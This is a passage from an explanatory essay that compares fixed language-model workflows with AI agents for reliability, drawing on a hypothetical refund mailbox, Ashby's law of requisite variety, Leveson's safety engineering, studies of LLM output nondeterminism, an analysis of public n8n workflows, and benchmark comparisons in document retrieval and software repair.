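The break-even point depends heavily on the invented figures. If the agent gets only 30% of the unforeseen cases right, rather than 60%, the workflow is better at any coverage above 0.87. If instead the agent gets 98% of the anticipated cases right, the workflow needs coverage above 0.98. It is therefore hard to say whether workflows are more reliable than agents in general without measurements from the task in question. The formula also counts every error equally, so a late reply counts as much as a payment to a stranger.

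### Why coverage is hard to know

Coverage is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because designers can't list the cases they didn't think of. If they build a test set from the cases they did think of, coverage on that test is 100%, and the test measures only *a*. With the figures above, the workflow would score 0.99 on such a test to the agent's 0.96, however badly it did on the real mail.

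A random sample of real emails avoids this problem, but it has to be large. Suppose the shop reads 500 emails and finds 28 that its designers had not anticipated. Coverage is then 94.4%, just above the break-even point. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 96%, so the shop still wouldn't know which system is better. Narrowing that to plus or minus half a percentage point would take about 8,000 emails. Someone would also have to decide whether the design had provided for each email, and reasonable people might disagree about a customer who mentions a second order only in passing.

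*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), by the industrial reliability specialists Pan, Hong and Xie, notes that operators rarely record how much a system has been used, which is needed to calculate any failure rate. The paper argues that a claim of reliability makes sense only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same.

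Conditions often change after a system is tested. If the shop starts a two-for-one offer in November, emails about two orders might rise from 2% of requests to 10%. With the invented figures, coverage falls from 98% to 90%, and the workflow's error rate rises from 2.8% to 9.9%. The code hasn't changed, and every email still follows a path that the developers could have named in advance. The agent's error rate rises less, from 4.7% to 7.6%, so the workflow was the more reliable system in October but is the less reliable one by December. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions move away from those of the original test.

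Coverage can also improve. The shop could replace the mailbox with a web form that accepts one order at a time, so the customer would submit the second order as a separate request. Almost all requests would then fit the workflow, though its code would barely change.

### Ashby and the number of responses

The suspicion that a fixed set of steps is too simple for a varied world has a well-known mathematical form, the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby proved something narrower than the claim people often cite the law to support, that a rigid system can't control a complicated environment.

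He described a game for two players. D, the disturbance, picks a row in a table. R, the regulator, sees D's choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R's goal is to get a particular outcome. In the refund mailbox, the rows would be the kinds of request customers send, the columns would be the responses the workflow can give, and the goal would be a request settled correctly.

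Ashby first assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. For the mailbox, this means that each response is right for at most one kind of request. If customers send twelve kinds of request and the workflow has four responses, it can settle at most four kinds correctly. More generally, the number of different outcomes can't be smaller than the number of rows divided by the number of columns. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and measured it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

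V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

If R always gives the same response, the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do. In Ashby's example, a press photographer has to take pictures in 20 situations that differ in light and distance. To get equally good negatives of them all, the photographer needs a camera with at least 20 settings.

Under these assumptions, no amount of testing can make a workflow with too few responses reliable. The limit comes from counting the cells in a table and doesn't depend on how advanced the technology is. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment".

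But the assumption about columns is usually false for office work. "Refund the order in full" is the right response to a broken lamp, a late delivery and a parcel that never arrived. Ashby also covered the case where each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, which makes the minimum number of outcomes *k* times smaller. If each of the four responses is right for three kinds of request, they may be enough for all twelve.

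*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls Ashby's principle "a limited tautology" and says that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to miss good options. Principia Cybernetica's page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet can usually find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment. The example does not refute Ashby's theorem, because the theorem assumes that no single action works against many dangers, but it does show that a short list of responses is not enough to conclude that a system will fail.

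The law also isn't a reason to prefer agents over fixed workflows. A system needs enough responses to succeed, but it must also pick the right one, and an agent with thousands of possible actions can pick badly. A workflow can also have many responses even when the order of its steps is fixed. For example, one that looks up a price and refunds that amount can make as many different refunds as there are prices.

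Ashby's work is more useful for finding where a workflow loses information. He noted that a regulator's capacity as a channel of communication limits how well it can regulate. In the refund mailbox, the extraction step passes on only one order number. The developers could add a hundred branches to the refund rule, but none could respond to the second order, because the steps after extraction receive no information about it.

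### Leveson and the meaning of reliability

The argument for fixed workflows ends with a claim about safety, but engineers have reasons to doubt that a reliable system is necessarily safe. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, opens a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by questioning the belief that a system is safe if its components don't fail. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses.

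One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars in 1999. As its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both worked as specified. The designers had not allowed for how they would interact.

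Leveson's "reliability" therefore differs from result reliability, because she judges a component against its specification rather than the final outcome against what was right in that case. By her definition, the refund mailbox's extraction step is reliable because it records one order number, as its developers specified, even though the customer with two broken orders loses half her refund.

Her distinction also applies to whole systems, which can fulfil their purpose and still do harm. She describes a chemical plant that reliably makes its chemicals while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. The shop's equivalent would be a workflow that calculates every refund correctly but includes another customer's address in the reply. Checking only the refund amounts would miss this.

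Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", so a company can't make a workflow safe just by checking that each step meets its specification. She supports this conclusion with examples, and one good example is enough to show that something can happen. But her examples, like the failures of older automation, don't provide a failure rate.

They also don't show that a system such as an agent should be free to depart from its instructions. Leveson mentions operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and others who contributed to accidents by following procedure, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. But she says that departing from procedure can cause accidents too, and she doesn't count how often each happens.

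One of Leveson's observations supports the case for workflows. She writes that older designs were more "intellectually manageable", so engineers could think through the interactions between components and test them thoroughly. Modern high-tech systems are often too complex for that. A five-step workflow may still be simple enough, if its developers consider what each step will do with every kind of output from the one before.

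### Why a repeatable failure is worth something

A defender of fixed workflows can accept that a predictable path doesn't ensure a reliable result and still prefer a system that fails the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues make this case by comparing two models with the same accuracy. If a model fails on a fixed set of tasks that people can identify, its developers can debug those tasks and put safeguards around them, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

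Suppose the customer with two broken orders complains. A developer runs her email through the workflow again, gets the same partial refund, and sees from the log that the extraction step recorded only order 1041. The developer changes the step to record a list of order numbers and has the code look up each one. She then adds the email to the tests that run before every release, so the team will know if a later change brings the fault back.

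An agent that mishandles the same email in one run out of five is harder to repair. The developer would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If she changed the agent's instructions and tried the email five times, she would get five correct refunds about a third of the time even if her change had done nothing.

In the formula, a repair raises *c* by turning unforeseen cases into anticipated ones. With the invented figures, the workflow is behind the agent at 90% coverage. If the developers fix faults that affect another 5% of the mail, the workflow moves slightly ahead, by 0.946 to 0.942. Comparing the two systems on the day of release would miss this improvement. The agent's developers can improve it too, but they will find it harder to confirm that a particular fix has worked.

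Each repair handles only the cases it was written for, as McCarthy's cholera example showed for expert systems. Repairs also complicate the workflow. If each one adds another yes/no branch that every email must pass through, ten repairs would turn the shop's eight paths into 8,192, too many for the developers to check by hand.

The more serious limitation is that someone has to notice the failure before anyone can reproduce it. If only one customer in 40 complains about a half-refund, the shop will on average make 40 of them before the first complaint. Repeatability can also make the fault harder for the shop to spot on its own. An easy way to look for errors is to run the same email twice and compare the results. The workflow would refund only order 1041 both times, so the comparison would find nothing wrong. If an agent refunded both orders on one run and only one on the next, the difference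 would give someone a reason to read the email.

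## Does a language model inside the steps remove the brittleness?

The argument that a repeatable failure is easier to repair assumes that a workflow will fail the same way twice. MYCIN did, because people had written all of its rules. In the refund mailbox, a language model does three of the five steps. The model can handle wording that a rule would miss, but it makes the workflow's behavior harder to predict.

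### Reading what no rule anticipated

Suppose the shop had identified refund requests with a rule that looks for the word "refund". The rule would miss "I want my money back" and wrongly flag "thanks for the quick refund". The developers could add more keywords, but customers would keep finding other ways to ask. A language model can usually classify both emails correctly, although nobody listed either sentence in advance.

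*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) compares three ways to sort 6,003 automated workflows by main task, such as summarizing or translating. On a random, hand-labeled sample of 200, keyword rules got 81 right and a language model got 192. The rules put too many workflows under "information extraction" because words such as "extract" and "parse" also appear in descriptions of other work. A smaller text classifier with no training for this task got only 29 right, so replacing rules with a model doesn't guarantee an improvement. A more careful set of keywords might have done better than 81, though the gap to 192 is large.

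This part of the historical record therefore applies poorly to fixed language-model workflows. A language model raises *b*, the accuracy on unforeseen cases in the formula for result reliability, for emails that are unusual only in their wording.

The shop also loses a safeguard. MYCIN rejected words it didn't know, but a language model that has to choose from a list of categories will choose one for almost any text, including an email the list was never meant to cover.

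### What stays rigid

The developers of the refund mailbox still decide what each step may return and which step comes next, and a better model doesn't change those decisions.

Suppose a customer writes that her lamp sparked and scorched a shelf, and that she wants her money back. The model correctly returns "refund request", and the shop refunds her but keeps selling the lamp. The model could probably have recognized a fire hazard if the developers had asked about one, but the step can return only a category. MYCIN's advice on cholera failed in a similar way, except that in that case the program had no information about the danger to the patient.

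The workflow also fixes how many items it can handle. The extraction step records only one order number, so it drops one of the customer's two broken orders no matter how well the model reads her email.

The order of the steps causes trouble when a customer gives her name and the date of purchase but no order number. An employee would find the number by searching for her name. The workflow always extracts the number before it looks anything up, and it can't go back.

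The steps also don't check whether the shop has already refunded the customer, so someone who hears nothing for a day and writes again could get two refunds for one lamp. The model can't prevent this because it never receives the shop's payment records.

Developers can repair each of these faults once they know about it, but upgrading the model won't repair any of them.

### The same email, a different answer

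A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same email often produces different outputs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the way servers batch requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. The shop's output therefore depends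 slightly on how many other people are using the server.

The effect is usually too small to change which token the model chooses, but it can do so when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small model, running each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19%, all among the 4.3% in which the top two scores were closest. The share of affected outputs is much higher because one changed token can change the rest of the text. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of outputs differed somewhere between the two conditions.

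Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the arithmetic so that it no longer depended on how requests were batched, all 1,000 answers were the same.

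A test on a quiet server can miss variation in a model's output. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of language models in clinical work, reports that each of 12 temperature-zero tests gave the same output on all 20 calls when the requests ran one at a time. With other traffic on the server, four of the 12 gave more than one output.

When a model answers the same request again, a change in wording may be harmless, but a change in its decision can do harm. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured both kinds of change. Suzuki sent the same 70 requests five times a day on two days to 14 commercial services, which offered seven models through two routes each. The task resembled a classification step in a workflow. For each request, the model had to judge whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met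 a certain requirement, answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence.

Twelve of the 14 services changed at least one answer over the two days. The table gives the results for six of them on the first day.

| Model and route | Requests with a changed answer (of 70) | Requests with changed evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | 14 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 |
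| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's Gemini API | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered one request "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times in one day. Even the steadiest services changed some answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered each request the same way all day, but on the second day its answer changed for one request by one route and for two by the other.

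Most of these models could not be set to a temperature of zero. Eight of the services rejected the setting, and the four Google services accept it but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, found that OpenAI's own interface returned an error when a request tried to set the temperature of a reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering. The study also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models, returned a normal answer, so a developer using it would have no sign that the setting had done nothing.

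Suzuki's documents ran from 12,000 to about 500,000 characters, and a three-sentence email might produce less variation. The study measured only whether the answers repeated and didn't check whether they were right. Suzuki works for a company that sells a system designed to avoid this variation, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results for that system.

A company that runs its own model can remove much of the variation. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, with eight streams of requests at once. With the standard arithmetic, the answer changed on five of the 70 requests. With arithmetic that doesn't depend on which requests are processed together, all 350 outputs matched those from a run with one request at a time, but the work took 18% longer.

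Without such measures, some faults in the refund mailbox repeat on every run and others may not. The single field for an order number always loses the second order. But if the model misclassifies a certain email in one run out of ten, a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. The fixed path still helps her because she can see in the log which step went wrong and rerun only that step.

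### Rephrased instructions and replaced models

Small changes in wording can also alter what a model does. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions and measured how much the models' accuracy fell. Some models lost much more than others, and the latest ones were only modestly better. Most models coped well with a seemingly harder test, in which tools failed at random with a probability of 20%.

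These were tests of agents, so they don't show how much accuracy a fixed workflow would lose. But a workflow's classification step also depends on written instructions. If a developer rewrites one sentence of the instructions after a complaint about refunds, she has reason to recheck how the step sorts delivery questions. A keyword rule is often even more sensitive to wording, but anyone can read the keywords and see what the rule will miss.

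A shop that rents its model over the internet also depends on the provider not to change it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models over more than four months. The researchers requested a single token each time and recorded the probabilities behind it, since a lasting shift suggests that the provider has changed something. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, or about 15%. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. A shift in probabilities doesn't mean that the answers got worse. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers that they couldn't share details.

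Hosting faults can have a similar effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

The provider's model can change while the workflow's code stays the same, without triggering an error message. For the shop, this is much like the RPA script that reads the wrong box after a supplier rearranges a web page. Such changes weaken the claim that companies can audit a workflow because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model that compliance documents refer to may not be the one customers are using.

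### How errors pass between steps

If each step in a five-step workflow is right 98% of the time, the chance that all five are right is about 90% (0.98⁵). With ten steps, it is about 82%. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that any wrong step makes the outcome wrong.

The second assumption often fails because the same odd email can confuse several steps, especially if they all use the same model. At 98% accuracy, each of the five steps gets 20 out of 1,000 emails wrong. The workflow then gets 20 emails wrong if every step fails on the same ones, and 100 wrong if every error falls on a different email. So its overall accuracy is between 90% and 98%, as long as each step is 98% accurate when handling real mail, and the usual calculation gives a result close to the worst case.

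The result can be much worse if the 98% comes from testing each step separately. Suppose one step shortens long emails and the next extracts the order numbers. The extraction step may score 98% on full emails but only 90% on the shortened ones, which sometimes leave out a detail it needs. If the other four steps are right 98% of the time, the overall figure falls to about 83%, even though every step scored 98% when tested alone.

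In other cases, an early error makes no difference. If a model records a broken lamp as a late delivery and the shop gives the same refund for both, the customer still gets the right amount.

Suzuki ran the same pipeline on two types of graphics chip and recorded what changed at each stage. The pipeline converted documents into numbers for searching, retrieved the six most relevant passages for each question, and had a model answer it. The search numbers changed for every document, but the retrieved passages changed for only 126 of the 776 questions, and the final answer changed for 34. In 30 of those 34 cases, the model had received the same text on both chips, so the altered passages can explain at most four of the changed answers.

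Most of the earlier differences therefore disappeared along the way. But they were mainly tiny numerical ones, and a wrong order number is unlikely to disappear like that, because the next step will look up whatever number it receives.

Developers often try to catch these errors by requiring a set format, such as four digits for an order number. Suppose a customer gives no order number but mentions that she bought her lamp in March 2026. The model has to return four digits, so it returns 2026. If the shop has an order with that number, the lookup succeeds and the code applies the refund rule to another customer's purchase.

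Tang and colleagues describe a public workflow for tracking invoices that has several better checks. Software turns a scanned invoice into text, and a Claude model extracts the amounts and other details. Code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records, and the workflow sends ambiguous cases to a person. Tang and colleagues warn that these checks still don't fully verify the extracted details against the original invoice. If the scanning software reads $960 as $900, the model, which receives only the text, can copy $900 correctly and the code will find a valid number.

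### What 6,003 public workflows contain

The invoice tracker comes from n8n, a platform where users automate work by connecting applications in a diagram. Tang and colleagues collected public n8n workflows that use language models, removed duplicates, and analyzed the files describing the remaining 6,003. They didn't run the workflows.

Only 23% of the workflows were simple chains, and most of the others had branches, loops or several separate parts. The most common main task was writing text (31%), followed by extracting information (18%). Another 17% mainly did planning or agentic work, so the collection includes agent loops as well as fixed workflows.

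The researchers first looked for platform-level error handling, the n8n settings and steps that take effect when something fails to run properly. They found it in 1,829 workflows, or 30%. They traced each error handler back through the diagram to see whether it came after a model's output, and didn't count the handler if they reached another tool or error handler first. With this cautious method, they could trace error handling to a model in 684 workflows, or 11% of the total.

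Most of this error handling was light. Nearly half of the 5,383 error handlers set what happens after a step fails, which can include continuing the workflow. About a third retried the step, and only 111 stopped the workflow with an error. None of these settings would detect a half-refund, because every step in the refund mailbox ran normally. A setting that lets a workflow continue could even hide an otherwise obvious failure, if later steps accept the missing data.

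Tang and colleagues also followed each model's output forward for up to six steps, to see whether it could reach an outside action such as sending an email or updating a database.

| Where the model's output goes | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To an outside action, through a branch, parser or other control step | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| To an outside action, with no detected check | 1,592 | 26.52% |
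| To no outside action that the search found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| To an outside action, through a detected human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

A control step in the first row doesn't have to test whether the output is right. For example, the refund mailbox would belong in that row, and its half-refund passed every check.

Each workflow also got only one label, even if its outputs took several routes. A workflow with human approval on any route went in the human-approval row, and any other workflow with a control step on at least one route went in the first row. The refund mailbox's reply goes straight from the model to the customer, but its single label would not show this. The share of workflows with at least one unchecked route may therefore be higher than 26.52%.

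The true rate of human control may be higher than 2.78%, because the search counted only explicit signs of it, such as an approval step. The search could miss a workflow that saves a draft email for an employee to send, even though that leaves the decision with a person. Tang and colleagues inspected 200 workflows by hand and confirmed that their software had traced the routes correctly, but that check can't show what people do outside the diagram.

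The more serious limitation is that these are public templates, and many may be tutorials or demonstrations. A company might add an approval step before using one, and the collection doesn't include workflows that companies keep private. The files also don't record real runs, so the study can't show how often any of these designs gave a wrong result. Human checking was far more common in the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed. Their question covered more than approval before each action, but the difference is still a reason not to treat the templates as typical of systems in use.

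## Do agents do better than fixed pipelines?

Finding out whether agents do better than fixed workflows requires running both on the same tasks and comparing the outcomes, which wasn't possible in the study of n8n files. Researchers have made this comparison for fetching files from a website, searching documents and repairing software. Neither design did better in every comparison, and some of the systems they call agents contain a good deal of fixed code.

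### Fetching reports from a medical portal

A breast specialist in Brazil used to look up each of her patients in a laboratory's web portal and download their mammography and ultrasound reports by hand. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*) built two systems to do this for her: a scripted robotic process automation (RPA) bot, and an agent that operated a web browser using Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, inexpensive model from Google.

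Each system worked through the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. In each round it had to download 71 reports and ignore everything else in the portal, including older exams, duplicates and pre-surgery letters with similar names. Over the two rounds, each system made 456 decisions about whether to download a document.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded (of 142) | 142 | 137 |
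| Other documents wrongly downloaded (of 314) | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The accuracy figures make both systems look better than they are, because a robot that downloaded nothing would have decided correctly 69% of the time. The counts in the first two rows are more informative.

Most of the agent's mistakes came in the first round, when it found 66 of the 71 reports, a recall of 92.96%. A week later it found all 71. The published percentages work out to 12 mistakes of both kinds combined for the agent in the first round and four in the second, compared with two or three for the script in each round. A clinic that tested the agent only in the second round would have judged it nearly as accurate as the script. Schulz and colleagues leave the cause of the change for future work.

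They also report that both systems had a "complete download rate" of 100%. They define this as the share of registered patients for whom a system collected every expected report, excluding four patients the laboratory had never registered. But if the agent missed five reports in the first round, at least one patient's set was incomplete, so the agent's rate can't be 100%. Schulz and colleagues rely on this figure to conclude that the two designs were equally reliable and differed mainly in time and cost, so the five missing reports are a reason to doubt that conclusion.

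The portal displays each report in a frame, a page within the page. The script made its five errors because, when there were several frames, it chose the largest, which was sometimes the wrong one, or tried to read a frame that was still loading. The hypothetical payment script that reads the third box on the page, whatever the box contains, has the same kind of fault. The developers first suspected the size of the browser window, then found the cause in the logs and corrected the rule. The failures didn't recur in later tests, and the repair is a fair example of why a repeatable fault is easier to fix.

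The cause of the agent's wrong downloads is less clear. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model may have misinterpreted some documents. But they also describe program code doing that check, by searching for the same phrases as the script did. Code also filtered the exams by date and keyword, saved the files and kept track of duplicates. The model mainly decided how to navigate the portal, and even for that, its instructions were to search for the patient's full name first and then the first name alone. So this was an agent loop inside a fixed workflow, and the study compares ways of navigating a website more than ways of doing the whole job.

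The portal's layout never changed during the study, so the study didn't test the situation in which people expect an agent to be worth using. In terms of the coverage formula, it measured accuracy on anticipated cases and gave almost no information about the rest.

On 1,000 reports, the agent would cost $157 more to run, perhaps the price of two hours of a developer's time. Neither running cost includes building or repairing the system, so fixing the pipeline after one layout change could offset the difference. If the laboratory redesigned its portal every month, the agent might be cheaper overall, provided that it coped with the new design. But at the rate observed in the study, it would also miss about 35 of those 1,000 reports, which for mammograms probably matters more than the $157.

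### Searching documents before answering

A language model can't answer questions about a company's internal manuals if it has never received them. Developers often solve this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection for passages related to the question and adds the best ones to the request. The model then uses those passages to write its answer.

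Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared a fixed version of this process with an agent. Their fixed pipeline has five steps:

1. A router decides whether the question needs a search, by comparing it with example questions that the developers supplied.
2. A language model rewrites the question as a short passage that might answer it, because such a passage resembles the stored documents more closely than a question does.
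3. The software retrieves the documents closest to that passage.
4. A second, smaller model puts them in order of relevance.
5. A language model writes the answer.

The agent's only tool is the search. It decides whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again. In the cost tests, it never took more than three turns.

The researchers tested these decisions separately on up to four public datasets: financial questions, general questions, posts from a forum about English grammar, and FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. They also ran a basic search, which looks up every question in the user's own words.

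| Decision | Basic search | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to search, financial questions (F1) | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| When to search, grammar forum (F1) | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| When to search, FEVER claims (F1) | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query, four datasets (NDCG) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| How to rank the documents, two datasets (NDCG) | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

To test when a system searches, Ferrazzi and colleagues mixed genuine questions with an equal number of off-topic ones written by GPT-4o. The F1 score combines precision, the share of searches that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate searches that the system actually made:

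F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent beat the router on finance and grammar without needing example questions. On FEVER, it scored 23.3 points below the router and slightly below a system that always searches. The paper's text gives the gap with the router as 28.8 points, which doesn't match its table.

Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the poor FEVER result to the agent often searching when it shouldn't have. That would lower its precision, but its low score was for recall, at 49.3%. Solving the formula for precision gives about 94%, so the agent was almost always right when it searched, but it skipped about half of the claims it should have looked up. It plausibly answered these from memory because they concern general knowledge, despite a warning in its instructions that its knowledge might be out of date. An answer from memory can look just like one based on a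 document, so skipped searches are a likely source of silent failures.

The last two rows of the table use NDCG, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. If only one document is relevant, the score is 100 when it comes first and 50 when it comes third.

The agent was better on average at wording queries, mostly because of the general questions, where it scored 51.7 against 43.9. But on finance and grammar, the basic search beat both the agent and the fixed pipeline. The pipeline rewrote every question, including those that would have worked better unchanged. A developer who measured this could remove the rewriting step for those two collections, so the result is evidence against this pipeline on those questions, not against fixed pipelines in general.

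However, the pipeline's ranking model ranked documents much better than the agent did. The agent could search again to improve poor results, but it did so in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents were the same as before. A developer could give an agent the same ranking model, and Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend trying it. The gap therefore has more to do with the agent lacking that model than with who chooses the next step.

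For the financial questions, the researchers also had another language model judge whether each final answer was correct and complete. This comes closest to measuring how reliable the results were. They repeated the test with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 51.4% | 58.4% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| 8 | 93.7% | 91.0% |
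| 32 | 95.5% | 91.8% |

The agent did better with the smallest model, and the pipeline did better with the other three. That is surprising if fixed steps are meant to make up for a weak model. With the largest model, the gap is about 24 of the 648 questions and could partly reflect the judge's errors. On the grammar forum, where the same judge chose the better of two answers, it agreed with human annotators 65.4% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 71.9% of the time.

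Ferrazzi and colleagues summarize the agent's cost as "up to 3.6 times more". That figure is the average ratio of input tokens on the grammar forum, not of actual bills. On the financial questions, the agent read 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline. The agent took about one and a half times as long in both cases. With GPT-4.1-nano, one of the five models tested, the agent produced fewer output tokens than the pipeline, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

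### Repairing software

Software repair has a longer history, because researchers have tested hundreds of systems on the same problems. The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A system receives the report and the project's code, and must change the code to resolve the problem.

By 2024, many of the teams attempting SWE-bench were building agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether that was necessary and built a fixed pipeline with three phases:

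1. *Localization.* A language model reads a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, and a text search adds others. The model then reads an outline of the top three files, picks out the relevant parts, and finally chooses the places to edit.
2. *Repair.* The model writes 40 alternative fixes.
3. *Validation.* The model writes a test that is meant to reproduce the problem. Code runs the project's existing tests on every fix, keeps the fixes that break the fewest, and then applies the new test. If several fixes remain, it picks the one that the model produced most often.

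The model does skilled work in every phase but never chooses which phase comes next. With GPT-4o, the pipeline solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. Xia and colleagues compared these results with those published for other systems, several of which also used GPT-4o.

| System, using GPT-4o | Problems solved (of 300) | Average cost |
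|---|---|---|
| MentatBot (agent, closed source) | 114 | Not published |
| Agentless (fixed pipeline) | 96 | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 (agent) | 92 | Not published |
| Moatless (agent) | 74 | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 55 | $2.53 |

Agentless solved more problems than any agent with public code and more than many closed-source systems, but eight closed-source systems did better. The best of them solved 129 problems, but its owners hadn't released its code, so nobody outside could check how it worked. Agentless beat AutoCodeRover-v2 by four problems, which is too small a lead to mean much, especially since Xia and colleagues found that 13 of the problem descriptions (4.3%) already contained the exact fix. Agentless's lead over SWE-agent is harder to dismiss.

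Xia and colleagues argued that agents struggled because models used their tools imprecisely, chose poor actions from a very large number of options, and couldn't tell when the information they received was misleading. Because each action depended on earlier ones, a mistake could spoil the rest of a run that might last 30 or 40 turns. In the paper's opening summary, they attribute part of the difficulty to the "limited abilities of current LLMs". This argument was about the models of 2024, and it weakens as models get better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

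Newer results suggest that agents now do better than fixed pipelines. In *PhoenixRepair*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent-based system against the fixed pipeline Agentless and six existing agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Their system scored highest with each of the five recent models they used, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, and reached 76.0% with MiniMax-M2.5. So with the same model, at least one agent-based system now solves more problems than the pipeline that led the open-source field in 2024. SWE-agent, which had solved only 55 problems with GPT-4o, was the strongest of the six existing agents. Jiang and colleagues also say that Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal agent loop, performs strongly.

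But PhoenixRepair's developers fixed the order of its phases in advance, much as Xia and colleagues did, and put agent loops inside the phases. One agent first proposes several places in the code that might need editing. Other agents write and test a fix for each place, and a further agent ranks the results and keeps the better half. This repeats until one place is left, and then an agent writes the final fix using notes on the earlier attempts. PhoenixRepair's largest relative gain over SWE-agent was 7.8%, and some of that may come from making more attempts.

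A later review still supports a weaker form of the 2024 conclusion. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined 178 entries on two public rankings, representing 80 distinct approaches that ranged from a single model without an agent loop to teams of agents. They conclude that no single architecture consistently performs best. But the entries used different models, and most of the top ones relied on proprietary models, notably Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025. The rankings therefore can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model, as a comparison using the same model can.

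Agents also have an advantage in software repair that they lack in most office work. A project usually comes with hundreds of tests, so an agent can find out within minutes whether its change has broken something. The refund mailbox has no test to catch a mistake such as refunding a customer for only one of two broken lamps.

### Can an agent change its method?

None of these comparisons deliberately tests the systems on cases their designers hadn't planned for. The argument for using agents on such cases is that they can detect when their usual approach isn't working and try another, but this argument is largely theoretical.

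*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for inputs that are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the model's training data. Being out of distribution is close to being unforeseen, but not the same. The people who designed a form with space for one order number did not foresee an email about two broken lamps, but a language model has probably processed thousands like it.

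Wang and colleagues call a system agentic if it meets four conditions:

1. It diagnoses whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way.
2. It chooses between different responses on the basis of that diagnosis. At least one response adjusts the model itself and at least one does not.
3. At least one response uses something outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a person.
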